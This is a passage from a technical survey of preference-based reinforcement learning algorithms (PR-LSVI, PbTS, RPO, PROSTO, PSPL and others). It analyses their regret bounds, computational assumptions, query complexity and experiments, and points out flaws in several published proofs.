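where γ = √(κ + B²). Here ε is the threshold below which the learner considers an answer predictable and doesn't ask.

The first term is the regret from the questions the algorithm skips. Setting ε = 1/√T reduces this term to √(dT), which is smaller than the second. The regret then grows like √T, the best possible rate.

The second term comes from adding up the uncertainty over all rounds. In d dimensions, the squared norms ‖x‖²_Σ⁻¹ of the feature vectors x, each capped at 1, add up to about d log T, because each new vector enlarges Σ and so shrinks the norms of later vectors in that direction. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the norms themselves add up to about √(dT). For the rewards, Wu and Sun multiply this sum by an estimation error of order dγ. For the transitions, they multiply the sum by the number of steps H and an error of order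 d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ, which produces the term in the theorem. At d = H = 10, the transition part is about 10,000 times the reward part.

The √T term, which comes from learning transitions, also depends on γ, which describes how hard it is to learn from answers. This is because the algorithm samples the reward vector. In a direction that no comparison has covered, the noise has a standard deviation of √d·γ, so the sampled reward of a single step can be far outside the range from 0 to 1. The proof therefore has to allow estimated values of order Hdγ, although true values never exceed H. These inflated values are the targets of the next regression, and its error grows in proportion, which makes the √T term larger than the one for ordinary rewards by a factor of dγ. Clipping each sampled reward to between 0 and 1 would not be a simple fix, since it would destroy the cancellation between steps that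 keeps the totals accurate.

The third term comes from the truncation. The smaller the cutoffs, the longer the learner relies on the default value, and the theorem sets α_U = 1/(d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ). With this setting, the learner can use the default value, or a blend with it, at about d⁶H⁴γ² steps in total. Zanette and colleagues count a loss of at most H for each such step, while Wu and Sun count d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ. Multiplying Wu and Sun's per-step loss by the number of steps gives the third term.

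The published proof also contains a mistake that affects γ, in the step that converts errors in predicted probabilities into errors in rewards. Since the link function has a slope of at least 1/κ, a squared error in probability is at least 1/κ² times the squared error in reward, but the proof uses 1/κ. The straight-line link with κ = 2 is a counterexample, because its squared probability errors are a quarter of the squared reward errors, while the proof's bound requires at least half. For a general link, γ should therefore be √(κ² + B²). For Bradley-Terry, measuring the gap between probabilities with the Hellinger distance, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, recovers the stated γ up to a constant.

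### Running time

Each round consists of one maximum-likelihood fit, a few draws from normal distributions, and one regression per step. Wu and Sun state that for this to take polynomial time, the number of actions must be finite and the likelihood must be tractable to maximize, as it is under Bradley-Terry.

The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, since the algorithm computes values only for states it has visited. Zanette and colleagues contrast this with Yang and Wang's earlier algorithm for linear transitions, which may have to compute a value for every state.

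They estimate that their algorithm takes about d²AHK² operations over K episodes. The running time grows with the square of K because each episode changes the value estimates, and the learner has to recompute them for every state in its history. PR-LSVI plans in the same way, so its planning should take about as long. With d = H = 10 and two actions, a million rounds would require about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is slow but feasible, taking 23 days on a computer that performs a billion per second.

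### What the polynomial bound guarantees

A regret bound is informative only if it is below 2HT, the most that any learner could lose by running two policies for T rounds. For d = H = 10 and the logistic link, κ is about 22,000 and γ is about 148. Leaving out B, constants and logarithms, the √T term falls below 2HT after about 5 trillion rounds, while the third term, which is about 3 × 10²⁰, does so only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

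A small tabular problem with 5 states and 2 actions has d = 10, and with 10 steps it has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. The theorem guarantees nothing for this problem until the learner has had time to run each of them more than 10,000 times.

Only part of this is due to κ. With γ set to 1, the third term is still 10¹⁴, so the bound takes 5 trillion rounds to become informative. The bound for ordinary rewards is much better. Its constant term, d⁴H⁵, is 10⁹ here, and the trivial bound exceeds it after about 100 million episodes.

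These figures show that the bound is loose, and they don't predict how the algorithm would behave. An upper bound can exceed the true regret by any amount, and the proof repeatedly assumes the worst case. For example, the proof counts a loss of about 1.5 million for a single step under the default value, even though a whole episode is worth at most 10.

However, some of the pessimism comes from the algorithm's own settings. In the tabular case, the norm that the algorithm compares with its cutoffs is about 1/√n after n visits. With α_U at about 7 × 10⁻⁷, a state-action pair counts as unexplored until the learner has tried it about 2 trillion times at that step. Until then, the estimated future value is H − h for every action, so the learner picks the action with the highest sampled immediate reward and doesn't plan ahead. Anyone using PR-LSVI would choose much larger cutoffs and much less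 noise, which might work well, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose and leave improvements to future work. The comparison with ordinary rewards suggests that any looseness could come from the size of the sampled rewards, which inflates every later estimate, and from the loss counted for each step under the default value.

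## Posterior sampling and solver-based methods beyond linear transitions

PR-LSVI runs in polynomial time because it assumes that transitions are linear in known features, and few real environments come with such features. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Lee and Oh that the number of features a linear MDP needs can grow with the number of states. In that case, a linear MDP has little advantage over a tabular one.

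A learner can explore by random sampling without assuming linear transitions. It can sample a complete model of the environment from a posterior, or sample only a reward function and leave the transitions to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Both approaches leave some of the work to a subroutine that the theory assumes is available.

### Sampling a whole model

Wu and Sun's second algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), starts with a prior over transition models and a prior over reward functions. In every round, it updates the transition prior using the observed states and the reward prior using the person's answers. It then draws one transition model and one reward function, finds the best policy for that pair, and compares it with the policy from the previous round.

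Suppose the prior is split evenly between a model in which a door opens half the time and one in which it opens 80% of the time. If the door opens on each of the first three tries, the second model's probability rises to about 80%. PbTS then plans with that model in about four rounds out of five and with the other model in the rest.

The method is older than its use with preferences. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) applies it to tabular problems with ordinary rewards, and Novoseller and colleagues' Dueling Posterior Sampling adapted it to comparisons. PbTS extends it to arbitrary classes of candidate models. Its Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior, is at most of order

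H²·d_P·√(T·log 𝒩_P) + κ·d_R·√(T·log 𝒩_R) + εT,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_P and d_R are eluder dimensions, 𝒩_P and 𝒩_R are bracketing numbers, which measure the size of a class much as covering numbers do, and ε is again the threshold below which the learner doesn't ask. The eluder dimensions are of a kind that adds up absolute differences on past inputs instead of squared ones, which can only make them smaller. The reward quantities d_R and 𝒩_R describe the class of reward differences between two trajectories, because comparisons reveal nothing else about the reward.

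### Model error and reward-difference error

The proof relies on the true and sampled environments having the same distribution, given everything the learner has seen. The best policy's value in the true environment therefore equals, on average, the new policy's value in the sampled environment. So the learner's average loss in a round is how much higher the new policy's value is, on average, in the sampled environment than in the true one.

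Wu and Sun split this overstatement into two parts. The first, the model error, is the change in the policy's value when the true transitions replace the sampled ones and the reward stays as sampled. The second is the further change when the true reward replaces the sampled one.

Comparisons don't determine the level of rewards, so they can't control the second part directly. Wu and Sun therefore subtract the same quantity for the comparator. This doesn't change the average, because the comparator was fixed before the draw and so has the same value on average under the sampled reward as under the true reward. The subtraction leaves the error in the estimated difference in value between the new policy and the comparator, and the person's answers measure that difference.

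This argument doesn't need optimistic rounds, so PbTS avoids the extra noise and the factor of 40 that appear in the analysis of PR-LSVI. If the prior contains only rewards between 0 and 1, every sampled reward stays in that range, which keeps κ out of the transition term.

For the table with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the PbTS bound becomes informative after about 1.2 billion rounds, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁹ for PR-LSVI, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nearly all of the 1.2 billion rounds come from the reward term, where κ is about 22,000. But the two round counts come from different kinds of guarantees, because the PbTS bound holds only on average.

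### What an average over the prior promises

A worst-case regret bound holds in every environment of the class, while a Bayesian bound limits only the average over the prior, so it allows high regret in environments with low prior probability. Suppose the total regret over a million rounds, averaged over the prior, is 1,000. An environment with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 could account for all of it, with a regret of a million, or 1 per round.

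For a fixed environment with prior probability p, the regret is at most 1/p times the average regret under the prior. This bound still grows like √T, though the constant may be very large. Under a continuous prior, each single environment has probability zero, so the bound limits only the total prior probability of environments with high regret. It gives no guarantee if the true environment lies outside the prior's support.

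*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that analysis based on confidence bounds, the usual tool for optimistic algorithms, also yields a Bayesian regret bound for posterior sampling. In some cases, this Bayesian bound yields an ordinary regret bound.

Averaging over a prior is more natural for transitions than for human preferences. An engineer who has built similar robots may have a reasonable idea of how the next one will move. It is harder to say what distribution a person's preferences come from, and averaging over a prior that gives little weight to unusual preferences does little to protect the people who have them.

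### Computing the posterior

PbTS replaces the search over pairs of policies with two subroutines, one that samples from a posterior and one that plans in the sampled model. Wu and Sun identify the posterior as the bottleneck.

In the tabular setting, the transition posterior is easy to update. With a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for unknown probabilities, each observed transition adds one to a count. The reward posterior has no such closed-form update under the Bradley-Terry model. But if rewards are linear and the prior is normal, its density is log-concave, so Markov chain methods can draw approximate samples in polynomial time. No method with a comparable guarantee is known for neural networks.

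Practitioners often use a bootstrapped ensemble instead. They train several copies of a model, each on a different random reweighting of the data, and use a randomly chosen copy as if it were a posterior sample. Wu and Sun note that earlier work obtained competitive results on common benchmarks this way. But the regret proof requires the sample to have the same distribution as the truth, and an ensemble doesn't guarantee that. If the learner has never entered a distant room, every copy may predict that the room has no value. A true posterior would still give some probability to the room being valuable, so some of its samples would lead the learner to explore it.

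Wu and Sun also assume access to a standard planner, which is reasonable for systems where one exists. However, planning in the sampled model can be NP-hard when there are too many states to list.

### Randomized Preference Optimization

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), which does not model the transitions. It assumes that rewards are linear in d known features and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In every round, RPO fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and draws a reward vector from a normal distribution around the fit, as PR-LSVI does. It then passes the sampled reward to an ordinary solver, runs the resulting policy and the previous one, and collects a preference between the two trajectories.

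The reduction of Wang and colleagues also calls an existing algorithm, but that algorithm explores and the interface only labels its trajectories. In RPO, the sampled reward directs the search for information about preferences.

With high probability, the regret over T rounds is of order

√(κd³T),

up to logarithmic factors. PR-LSVI's main term contains d³√(κT), so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe their result as an improvement from d³ to d^(3/2). With 10 features, that reduces the factor from 1,000 to about 32.

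Comparing the regret bounds of PR-LSVI and RPO is misleading without context. Both bounds have a reward-learning part of order d^(3/2)·√(κT). The rest of PR-LSVI's bound comes from learning transitions, which RPO leaves to the solver. RPO's regret includes only the two policies it compares in each round, not any losses in episodes that the solver runs.

The theorem covers infinite-length episodes with rewards discounted by γ per step, so the range of possible total rewards scales with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. If features and reward weights can have norms up to 1, two totals can differ by 200, and κ is about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The bound is useful only if total rewards differ by much less than 200.

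### A guarantee for the final policy

A second version of RPO is designed to return a good final policy rather than to keep regret low. It draws the reward vector around zero instead of around the current estimate, so it explores wherever the reward is uncertain, even if the policies there are bad. After T rounds, it averages all its reward estimates and runs the solver on the average. The final policy falls short of the best by about √(κd³/T), so getting within ε of the best takes about κd³/ε² rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for randomized exploration, with or without preferences.

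The method works because a solver can approximately replace the hard search for two very different policies. Let π′ be the previous policy and φ(π) the average features of a policy π. Under the sampled reward, the lead of any fixed π over π′ is normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_V⁻¹, where V records the directions covered by past comparisons. The lead is at least one standard deviation above zero with a probability of about 16%.

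Let π be the policy whose comparison with π′ would be most informative. The solver's policy has a sampled lead at least as large as π's, apart from the solver's error. A typical draw in d dimensions can't give any pair a lead of more than about √d times that pair's standard deviation. So in roughly one round in six, the pair that RPO runs is within a factor of about √d of the most informative choice, and the learner finds it without solving MAX-CUT.

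The approximation adds a factor of d to the number of rounds. REGIME, which assumes the exact search, needs κ²d²/ε² comparisons. For d = 10, κ = 22,000 and ε = 1, REGIME needs about 48 billion comparisons and RPO needs 22 million. RPO's bound is lower despite the extra d because it is linear in κ, which a likelihood-based analysis makes possible under Bradley-Terry.

### What the solver has to do

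RPO needs a solver that, for any reward vector, returns a policy within ε of the best in polynomial time, with high probability. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list tabular and linear problems as settings where such solvers exist. Their theorem applies to general decision processes but assumes such a solver exists. For problems with linear V* and Q*, Kane and colleagues' result rules out a polynomial-time solver unless NP = RP.

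Even where a solver exists, RPO requires many episodes. The algorithm sets ε = 1/√T and calls the solver in every round. A typical solver needs about 1/ε² = T episodes per call, so T calls take about T² episodes, not counting any factors for the size of the problem. As in PR-LSVI, the sampled rewards can also be far larger than real ones, which in RPO makes the required accuracy harder for the solver to reach.

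In a simulator, these episodes take only computing time. A robot learning in the real world would spend nearly all its episodes inside the solver, and the regret theorem doesn't count the losses from those episodes. Learning the transitions once and reusing them for every sampled reward would avoid most of the solver's episodes. This requires a reward-free learner, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether a practical one can be used here.

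For practical use, they suggest proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that repeatedly makes a policy a little more likely to take actions that turned out better than expected. PPO has no general guarantee of ending within ε of the best policy. If every call to PPO falls short by a fixed amount, the regret bound gains a term proportional to T and no longer grows at the √T rate.

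The shortfall is likely to be worst where exploration matters most. If the sampled reward is high only in a room that random actions seldom reach, PPO may never find the room. RPO then never shows it to the person, however often the sampled rewards are high there. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues ran RPO with 30 PPO steps per round on a simulated cart that balances a pole, and its performance came close to that of PPO trained on the true reward. That task gives useful feedback almost immediately, so the result is little evidence of how RPO performs when exploration is hard.

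### Smooth environments without a finite list of features

Pavlovic and colleagues prove a result for a wider class than linear MDPs without assuming a solver. They describe the environment with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. A kernel acts like a list of infinitely many features, and assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in those features amounts to assuming that both are smooth.

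The PROSTO algorithm fits rewards to the answers by logistic regression and adds a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, which is the kernel version of PR-LSVI's noise. It uses an ordinary exploration bonus for the transitions. In each round, it makes two independent draws and compares the two resulting policies, so it doesn't reuse the previous round's policy.

PROSTO's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K for every kernel in the Matérn family, a common choice with an adjustable smoothness ν. If states and actions together have D dimensions, let b = 1 + 2ν/D. The leading power of K is then

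1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)).

The power approaches ½ for very smooth functions but is close to 1 for rough ones in many dimensions. The cart and pole have four state variables and one action, so D = 5, and with ν = 2.5 the power is 11/12. Halving the average regret then takes about 4,096 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times at the √K rate. The rate is slow because, as the required precision increases, the number of functions needed to approximate the class grows much faster than it does for linear functions, and the confidence sets must account for all of them.

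According to Pavlovic and colleagues, PROSTO runs in time polynomial in K. They know of only one reward-based algorithm with sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels, and of no polynomial-time implementation of it. If the running-time claim holds, PROSTO would provide a polynomial-time alternative, because a program that receives rewards can use them to generate Bradley-Terry preferences and run PROSTO on those.

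In principle, the same trick would turn PROSTO into a solver for RPO. In the cart example, however, an accuracy of 1/√T would take about T⁶ episodes per call, which is 10³⁶ episodes when T is a million rounds.

### Sampling value functions

PbTS learns a model of the transitions. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, instead directly sample a function Q that gives the total future reward of each action in each state. The new policy takes the action with the highest sampled Q value and is again compared with the previous policy.

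To update the posterior, the learner measures how well each candidate Q fits the answers. It first computes the immediate rewards that Q implies. If an action has a value of 8 under Q and the next state is worth 7.5 on average, the implied reward is 0.5. The learner then adds up these rewards along a trajectory and puts the total into the link function.

Feng and Fu call the method model-free, but it averages over next states, so they assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. They suggest that in practice the learner could estimate these by counting, with an error that shrinks like 1/√t for every state-action pair. Counting can't achieve this rate for pairs the learner hasn't tried.

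Their regret bound is of order

κH√(d·T·log 𝒩),

where d is the Bellman eluder dimension. This applies the idea of an eluder dimension to the gap between a candidate's value for an action and the value implied by the reward and the next state. It covers many problems that theorists know how to learn with few samples. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the logistic link, although its κ in fact grows exponentially with H.

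The bound applies to an enlarged class that must contain every function the posterior could produce. For linear functions, the enlarged class is still linear. For a finite class, Feng and Fu note that T rounds can produce 2ᵀ sets of answers, so both log 𝒩 and the bound may grow linearly in T. PbTS avoids this problem because its bound uses the logarithm of the original class's size.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the posterior becomes accurate at each step separately. Answers about whole trajectories don't always reveal which step earned a reward. If every trajectory earns 1 in total, either at its first step or at its second, the posterior remains split between the two possibilities forever. The squared errors at the second step then grow in proportion to T, while the proof requires them to grow only logarithmically. This example has zero regret, so it doesn't refute the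 theorem, but the published proof doesn't establish the theorem either. Wu and Sun avoid the problem by working with reward differences between whole trajectories. Feng and Fu report no experiments.

### Starting from old comparisons

The methods so far start without any preference comparisons. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues start with N existing comparisons and ask how to add K more to get the best possible final policy. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), is for tabular transitions and linear rewards.

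PSPL uses two parameters to model the reliability of the rater who labelled the old data. The first, β, describes how consistently the rater picks the trajectory that seems better to them. At β = 0, they pick either trajectory with equal probability. The second, λ, describes how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater judges by a copy of the true reward weights with added noise, which has a standard deviation of 1/λ in each direction.

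PSPL uses previously collected comparisons to form an informed prior. In each episode, it draws two complete environments, plans a policy for each, runs both policies and updates the posterior with the preference between them. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable environment.

The stated bound on the final shortfall is of order √(S²AH³/K), times a factor that falls exponentially as N grows if the rater is accurate enough. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the 10-state toy problem reaches 1 after about 200,000 episodes.

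The exponential factor can't be right for every dataset. Suppose most of the reward is in states that no trajectory in the old data reaches. More comparisons of such trajectories provide no information about those states, yet the bound goes to zero as N grows. The theorem assumes that the best policy reaches every state with positive probability, but it doesn't require this of the data. Any valid version would need a condition on the data's coverage.

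The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the experiments use a bootstrapped approximation, which the bound doesn't cover. To draw each sample, the learner keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, adds random draws from the prior, and finds the most probable parameters for this perturbed problem. The random draws help preserve disagreement among samples where there are no data.

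Averaged over five runs, the bootstrapped version had lower regret than Dueling RL and Dueling Posterior Sampling on two small control tasks, the car in the valley and RiverSwim, where the learner must swim against a current to reach the larger reward. Dueling Posterior Sampling started with the same previously collected data, but Dueling RL started with none, so only the comparison with Dueling Posterior Sampling is reasonably fair. Regret also fell as the rater became more consistent or better informed.

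The largest test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of generated images. Each trajectory was the sequence of steps an image generator takes to turn noise into a picture. PSPL's sample images had higher estimated rewards than Dueling Posterior Sampling's. This shows that the approximation can run on a large generative model, but estimated rewards are weaker evidence than new human comparisons.

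### The methods side by side

In the table, T and K count rounds, and "none" means that the method runs in polynomial time without an assumed subroutine.

| Method | Transitions and rewards covered | Guarantee | What must be assumed computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling Posterior Sampling, Novoseller and colleagues | Tabular; linear link | √T regret, only after transition estimates converge | None |
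| State-by-state method, Xu and colleagues | Tabular | PAC | None, but people must judge partial trajectories |
| Dueling RL, Pacchiano and colleagues | Tabular transitions; linear trajectory scores | Worst-case √T regret | Search for the most different pair of surviving policies |
| PbOP, Chen and colleagues | General classes with small eluder dimension; no reward function needed | Worst-case √T regret in chances of winning | Search over all pairs of policies |
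| P2R, Wang and colleagues | Whatever the base algorithm covers | PAC | The base algorithm, and the largest disagreement among surviving rewards |
| REGIME, Zhan and colleagues | Tabular or linear transitions; linear rewards | PAC | Search for the least-covered pair of policies |
| PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun | Linear MDPs | Worst-case √T regret | None with the logistic link and finitely many actions |
| PbTS, Wu and Sun | General classes with small eluder dimension | √T regret on average over the prior | Posterior sampling, and planning in the sampled model |
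| RPO, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Any transitions the solver can handle; linear rewards | Worst-case √T regret in comparison rounds, or a near-optimal final policy | An ordinary solver with accuracy 1/√T |
| Model-free Thompson sampling, Feng and Fu | Classes of Q with small Bellman eluder dimension; known transitions | √T regret claimed, with a gap in the proof | Posterior sampling over Q |
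| PSPL, *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* | Tabular transitions; linear rewards | Final shortfall of order 1/√K on average over the prior; needs a coverage condition | Posterior sampling |
| PROSTO, Pavlovic and colleagues | Smooth transitions and rewards (Matérn kernels) | Worst-case sublinear regret, slower than √K | None |

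## How many comparisons a learner must ask for

Most of the methods so far have a person compare two trajectories in every round. The learner gains almost no information from many of these comparisons, because the trajectories are nearly the same or because earlier answers have already established how much better one is than the other. A learner that could recognize these cases would need fewer comparisons.

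### Asking when two reward models disagree

The algorithms of Wu and Sun make this decision after running both policies. They consider two reward models, θ₀ and θ₁, drawn independently from the distribution that already drives exploration. Each model implies a lead of one trajectory over the other. The learner asks only if the two leads differ, on average over such draws, by more than a threshold ε:

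E|(φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹))·(θ₀ − θ₁)| > ε.

Suppose one trajectory's lead over another is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 under three equally likely reward models. Two independent random draws from these values differ by 0.36 on average, which is above ε = 0.1, so the learner asks for a comparison. If the lead is 5 under all three models, the learner doesn't ask, even though one trajectory is far better. It also never asks about two identical trajectories, since the lead is zero under every model.

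In PR-LSVI, the reward models come from a normal distribution, so the learner can compute the average disagreement between two models directly. It is about 1.13σᵣ‖φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹)‖_Σ⁻¹. PbTS has no such formula for nonlinear rewards, so the learner draws many pairs of models and averages their disagreements. If the disagreements are roughly normal, 1,000 pairs usually give the average to within 2 or 3%.

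Older active-learning rules search a confidence set instead. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses such a rule for one-step problems, where the learner sees a situation and picks two of A actions to compare. Its algorithm, AURORA, keeps every preference function whose predictions on the questions asked so far are close to the ones AURORA made. It finds the best action under each of these functions. If they all agree on one action, the learner takes it without asking for a comparison.

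To apply this rule, AURORA must check whether any surviving function favours a different action. This is a convex problem when rewards are linear, but there is no general efficient method for nonlinear classes. Sampling from the posterior avoids the search, if the learner can do so. If an ensemble of ten networks approximated the posterior, the learner would only have to compare 45 pairs of predictions. But if all ten networks were wrong in the same way, the learner wouldn't request a preference comparison.

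The two rules also stop requesting comparisons at different points. Suppose the surviving functions put the best action's lead anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. AURORA stops because the order is settled, while Wu and Sun's rule with ε = 0.1 may continue until the size of the lead is known. If two actions are almost tied, AURORA keeps requesting comparisons to determine which is better, even though choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

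AURORA asks for few comparisons when the best action is clearly better than the others. If the best action leads every other by at least Δ in every situation, Sekhari and colleagues show that AURORA asks for at most on the order of d²/Δ² comparisons, where d is the eluder dimension. This bound omits logarithms and factors that depend on A and the size of the confidence set. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ. Without such a lead, the bound can rise to one comparison per round.

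AURORA extends to tasks with H steps by running a separate copy for each step. An expert compares two actions by how much reward the expert's own policy would collect after each. This takes up to H times as many answers, and the learner can end up better than the expert. But the guarantee is relative to the expert, not the best possible policy, which makes exploration much easier.

### What skipping questions costs

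For PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun prove that the number of questions is at most of order

d⁴γ⁴/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where γ = √(κ + B²) as in the regret theorem.

This bound appears looser than necessary. The learner asks only when ‖φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹)‖_Σ⁻¹ is at least about ε/σᵣ, and, as in the regret proof, the capped squares of these norms add up to at most about d log T. The learner can therefore ask only about dσᵣ²/ε² questions, which is about d²γ²/ε² because σᵣ² is of order dγ². With 10 features, total rewards between 0 and 1, the logistic link and ε = 0.1, the stated bound is about 26 million answers and this count is about 51,000, leaving out B, constants and logarithms. For comparison, InstructGPT used about 30,000.

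A larger threshold saves answers but adds regret, because the learner acts on reward differences that it knows less precisely. Wu and Sun set ε = T⁻ᵇ for some b between 0 and ½. Looking only at the dependence on T, regret is then of order T¹⁻ᵇ and the number of questions is of order T²ᵇ. For a million rounds, with constants omitted:

| b | Threshold ε | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
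| 1/4 | 0.032 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. At the best regret rate, √T, the bound allows a comparison in every round, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner can ask for fewer.

A learner could achieve the same rates without a query rule. It could run any algorithm with √T regret, ask for a comparison in each of the first T²ᵇ rounds, and spend the remaining rounds running past policies picked at random. With b = ¼ and a million rounds, the first 1,000 rounds add a regret of about 32. The past policies then add about 1/32 per round on average, or about 31,600 over the remaining rounds.

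These exponents therefore don't show the benefits of Wu and Sun's rule. PR-LSVI keeps learning transitions from rounds in which it asks nothing, so it doesn't have to use answers to learn them. It can also ask late in training. In the building with the long series of doors, a learner that stopped asking after 1,000 rounds might never have asked about the top floor, while PR-LSVI would still ask about it on first getting there.

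For PbTS, Wu and Sun bound the expected number of questions, averaged over the prior, by the smaller of

κ²·d₂·log 𝒩_R/ε² and κ·d₁·√(T·log 𝒩_R)/ε,

again up to logarithmic factors. Here d₂ is the usual eluder dimension of the class of reward differences, and d₁ is the version in the regret bound, which is never larger. With ε = T⁻ᵇ, the bounds grow like T²ᵇ and T^(b+½). For a million rounds and b = ¼, the second is smaller only if d₁ is less than about 1/32 of d₂, ignoring the other factors. Wu and Sun leave open whether a single bound could combine d₁ with the better rate in T.

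### A lower bound from slot machines

Sekhari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve how this tradeoff depends on T. They show that worst-case regret is at least of order √(AT), however many questions the learner asks, and that any algorithm guaranteeing expected regret of order √A·T¹⁻ᵇ on every problem must ask at least on the order of T²ᵇ questions on some problem.

The proof starts with A slot machines, one of which pays Δ more on average than each of the others. The learner plays a machine in every round and can choose whether to see the payout. Raising the average payout of one of the worse machines by 2Δ makes it the best. A learner with low regret must rarely play this machine in the original problem and play it most of the time in the altered one, so it has to tell the two problems apart. It can do so only from the payouts it chooses to see, and each one from that machine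 carries information of order Δ², so it needs about 1/Δ² of them. The same is true of every other worse machine, so the learner must see about A/Δ² payouts in total, which is of order T²ᵇ when Δ is proportional to √A·T⁻ᵇ.

Sekhari and colleagues extend this to comparisons with the same kind of adapter that Chen and colleagues use, so the comparisons again follow a linear link.

The result applies to PR-LSVI because a one-step problem is a special case of a longer task. It also extends to Bayesian regret, because a prior split evenly between the original and altered problems gives the same result up to constants. But the hard problems have no transitions and κ = 2, so they don't show how the number of questions must depend on the horizon or on κ.

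The bounds differ widely in how they depend on the number of features, d. A problem with A machines is a linear problem with d = A, so the lower bound is about d/r² answers for an average regret of r per round. Skipping questions adds about ε√d per round to PR-LSVI's regret, so reaching the same r requires ε = r/√d. The stated bound is then d⁵γ⁴/r², and the direct count is d³γ²/r². With 10 features, even the direct count is at least 100 times larger than the lower bound.

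The lower bound's constants are small as well. For a million rounds and b = ½, the proven minimum is fewer than 300 answers. The bound rules out a better rate as T grows, but not large savings in a run of practical length.

### Asking in batches

Wu and Sun's query rule, to some extent, both reduces how often the learner needs human feedback and selects informative questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues overlook this when they write that earlier methods need feedback in every round and that Wu and Sun leave the selection of informative questions open. A narrower criticism is valid, because the rule only accepts or rejects each pair of trajectories as it comes, and the learner must wait for each answer before continuing.

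Their improved version of RPO collects many pairs of trajectories before asking anyone to compare them. In their analysis, how much a set of comparisons would narrow down the rewards depends on which trajectories the learner compares, not on the answers. The learner can therefore track how much information it would gain before it asks for any answers.

It does so with two matrices, V, which covers the comparisons that people have already made, and W, which adds every pair collected since. The larger the determinant of V, the smaller the volume of the confidence set for the reward weights. The learner closes the batch when the determinant of W exceeds 1 + C times that of V. Until then, it proceeds as in basic RPO but samples every reward vector from the same distribution. It compares each resulting policy with a fixed one, the solver's policy for the latest reward estimate.

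Such lazy updates come from earlier work on linear bandits. They limit the number of batches to about

(d/log(1 + C))·log(1 + T/d)

when trajectory features have length at most 1. For 10 features, C = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 166 batches, averaging 6,000 pairs each, and many people can label the pairs in a batch at once. (The published proof overstates what the selection step guarantees. With the correct guarantee, the limit is about 1.6 times higher.) Regret grows only by a factor of √(1 + C). The solver still has to run in every round, so the delays saved are those of waiting for people.

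Lazy updates change when the learner asks for comparisons, and a second step reduces how many it asks for. From the finished batch, the learner repeatedly picks the pair that would increase the determinant of V the most. It stops once the determinant matches that of W, or once it has picked as many questions as there are pairs. Finding the selection that maximizes the determinant, which statisticians call a D-optimal design, is a hard combinatorial problem, but this greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain in the determinant's logarithm.

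For example, suppose the reward depends on two features and V is diagonal, with entries 100 and 10 and determinant 1,000. Each new pair of trajectories differs by 1 in one of the features. After 54 pairs that differ in the first feature and 3 that differ in the second, the determinant of W is 154 × 13 = 2,002, which closes a batch with C = 1. Labelling every pair would take 57 answers. The greedy procedure selects only pairs that differ in the second feature, which is poorly covered, and 11 answers bring the determinant to 100 × 21 = 2,100.

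But the batch contains only 3 pairs that differ in the second feature, so the learner has to ask about each three or four times. The analysis treats the repeated answers as independent. As with P2R, a single person would probably repeat the first answer, so the learner would gain less than the determinant indicates.

In the worst case, the learner still requests about as many comparisons as it collects pairs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound makes this unavoidable for √T regret, and they rely on experiments for evidence that the learner can request fewer comparisons.

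### The cart and pole

The test is the cart-and-pole experiment in which basic RPO performed almost as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The simulator's reward function generated the preferences. Each run had 30 rounds, and each round had 30 PPO steps and five pairs of 150-step trajectories to compare, so a run used at most 150 answers. Each method had ten runs.

The version with lazy updates and the version that also selects its comparisons performed about as well as basic RPO. The version with selection reached the highest reward and used clearly fewer comparisons than the other two. Variants designed only to find a good final policy gave a similar result at the end of training, although, as expected, their policies performed poorly during training.

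Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that PPO read the true reward about 4.9 million times, while RPO used at most 150 binary answers. This is a fair comparison of human effort if a person would otherwise have to supply each reward, but it doesn't show that RPO learned from less experience. The PPO baseline corresponds to 50 updates, while RPO's 30 rounds of 30 steps make 900. If each update used the same amount of data, RPO needed 18 times as much simulated experience.

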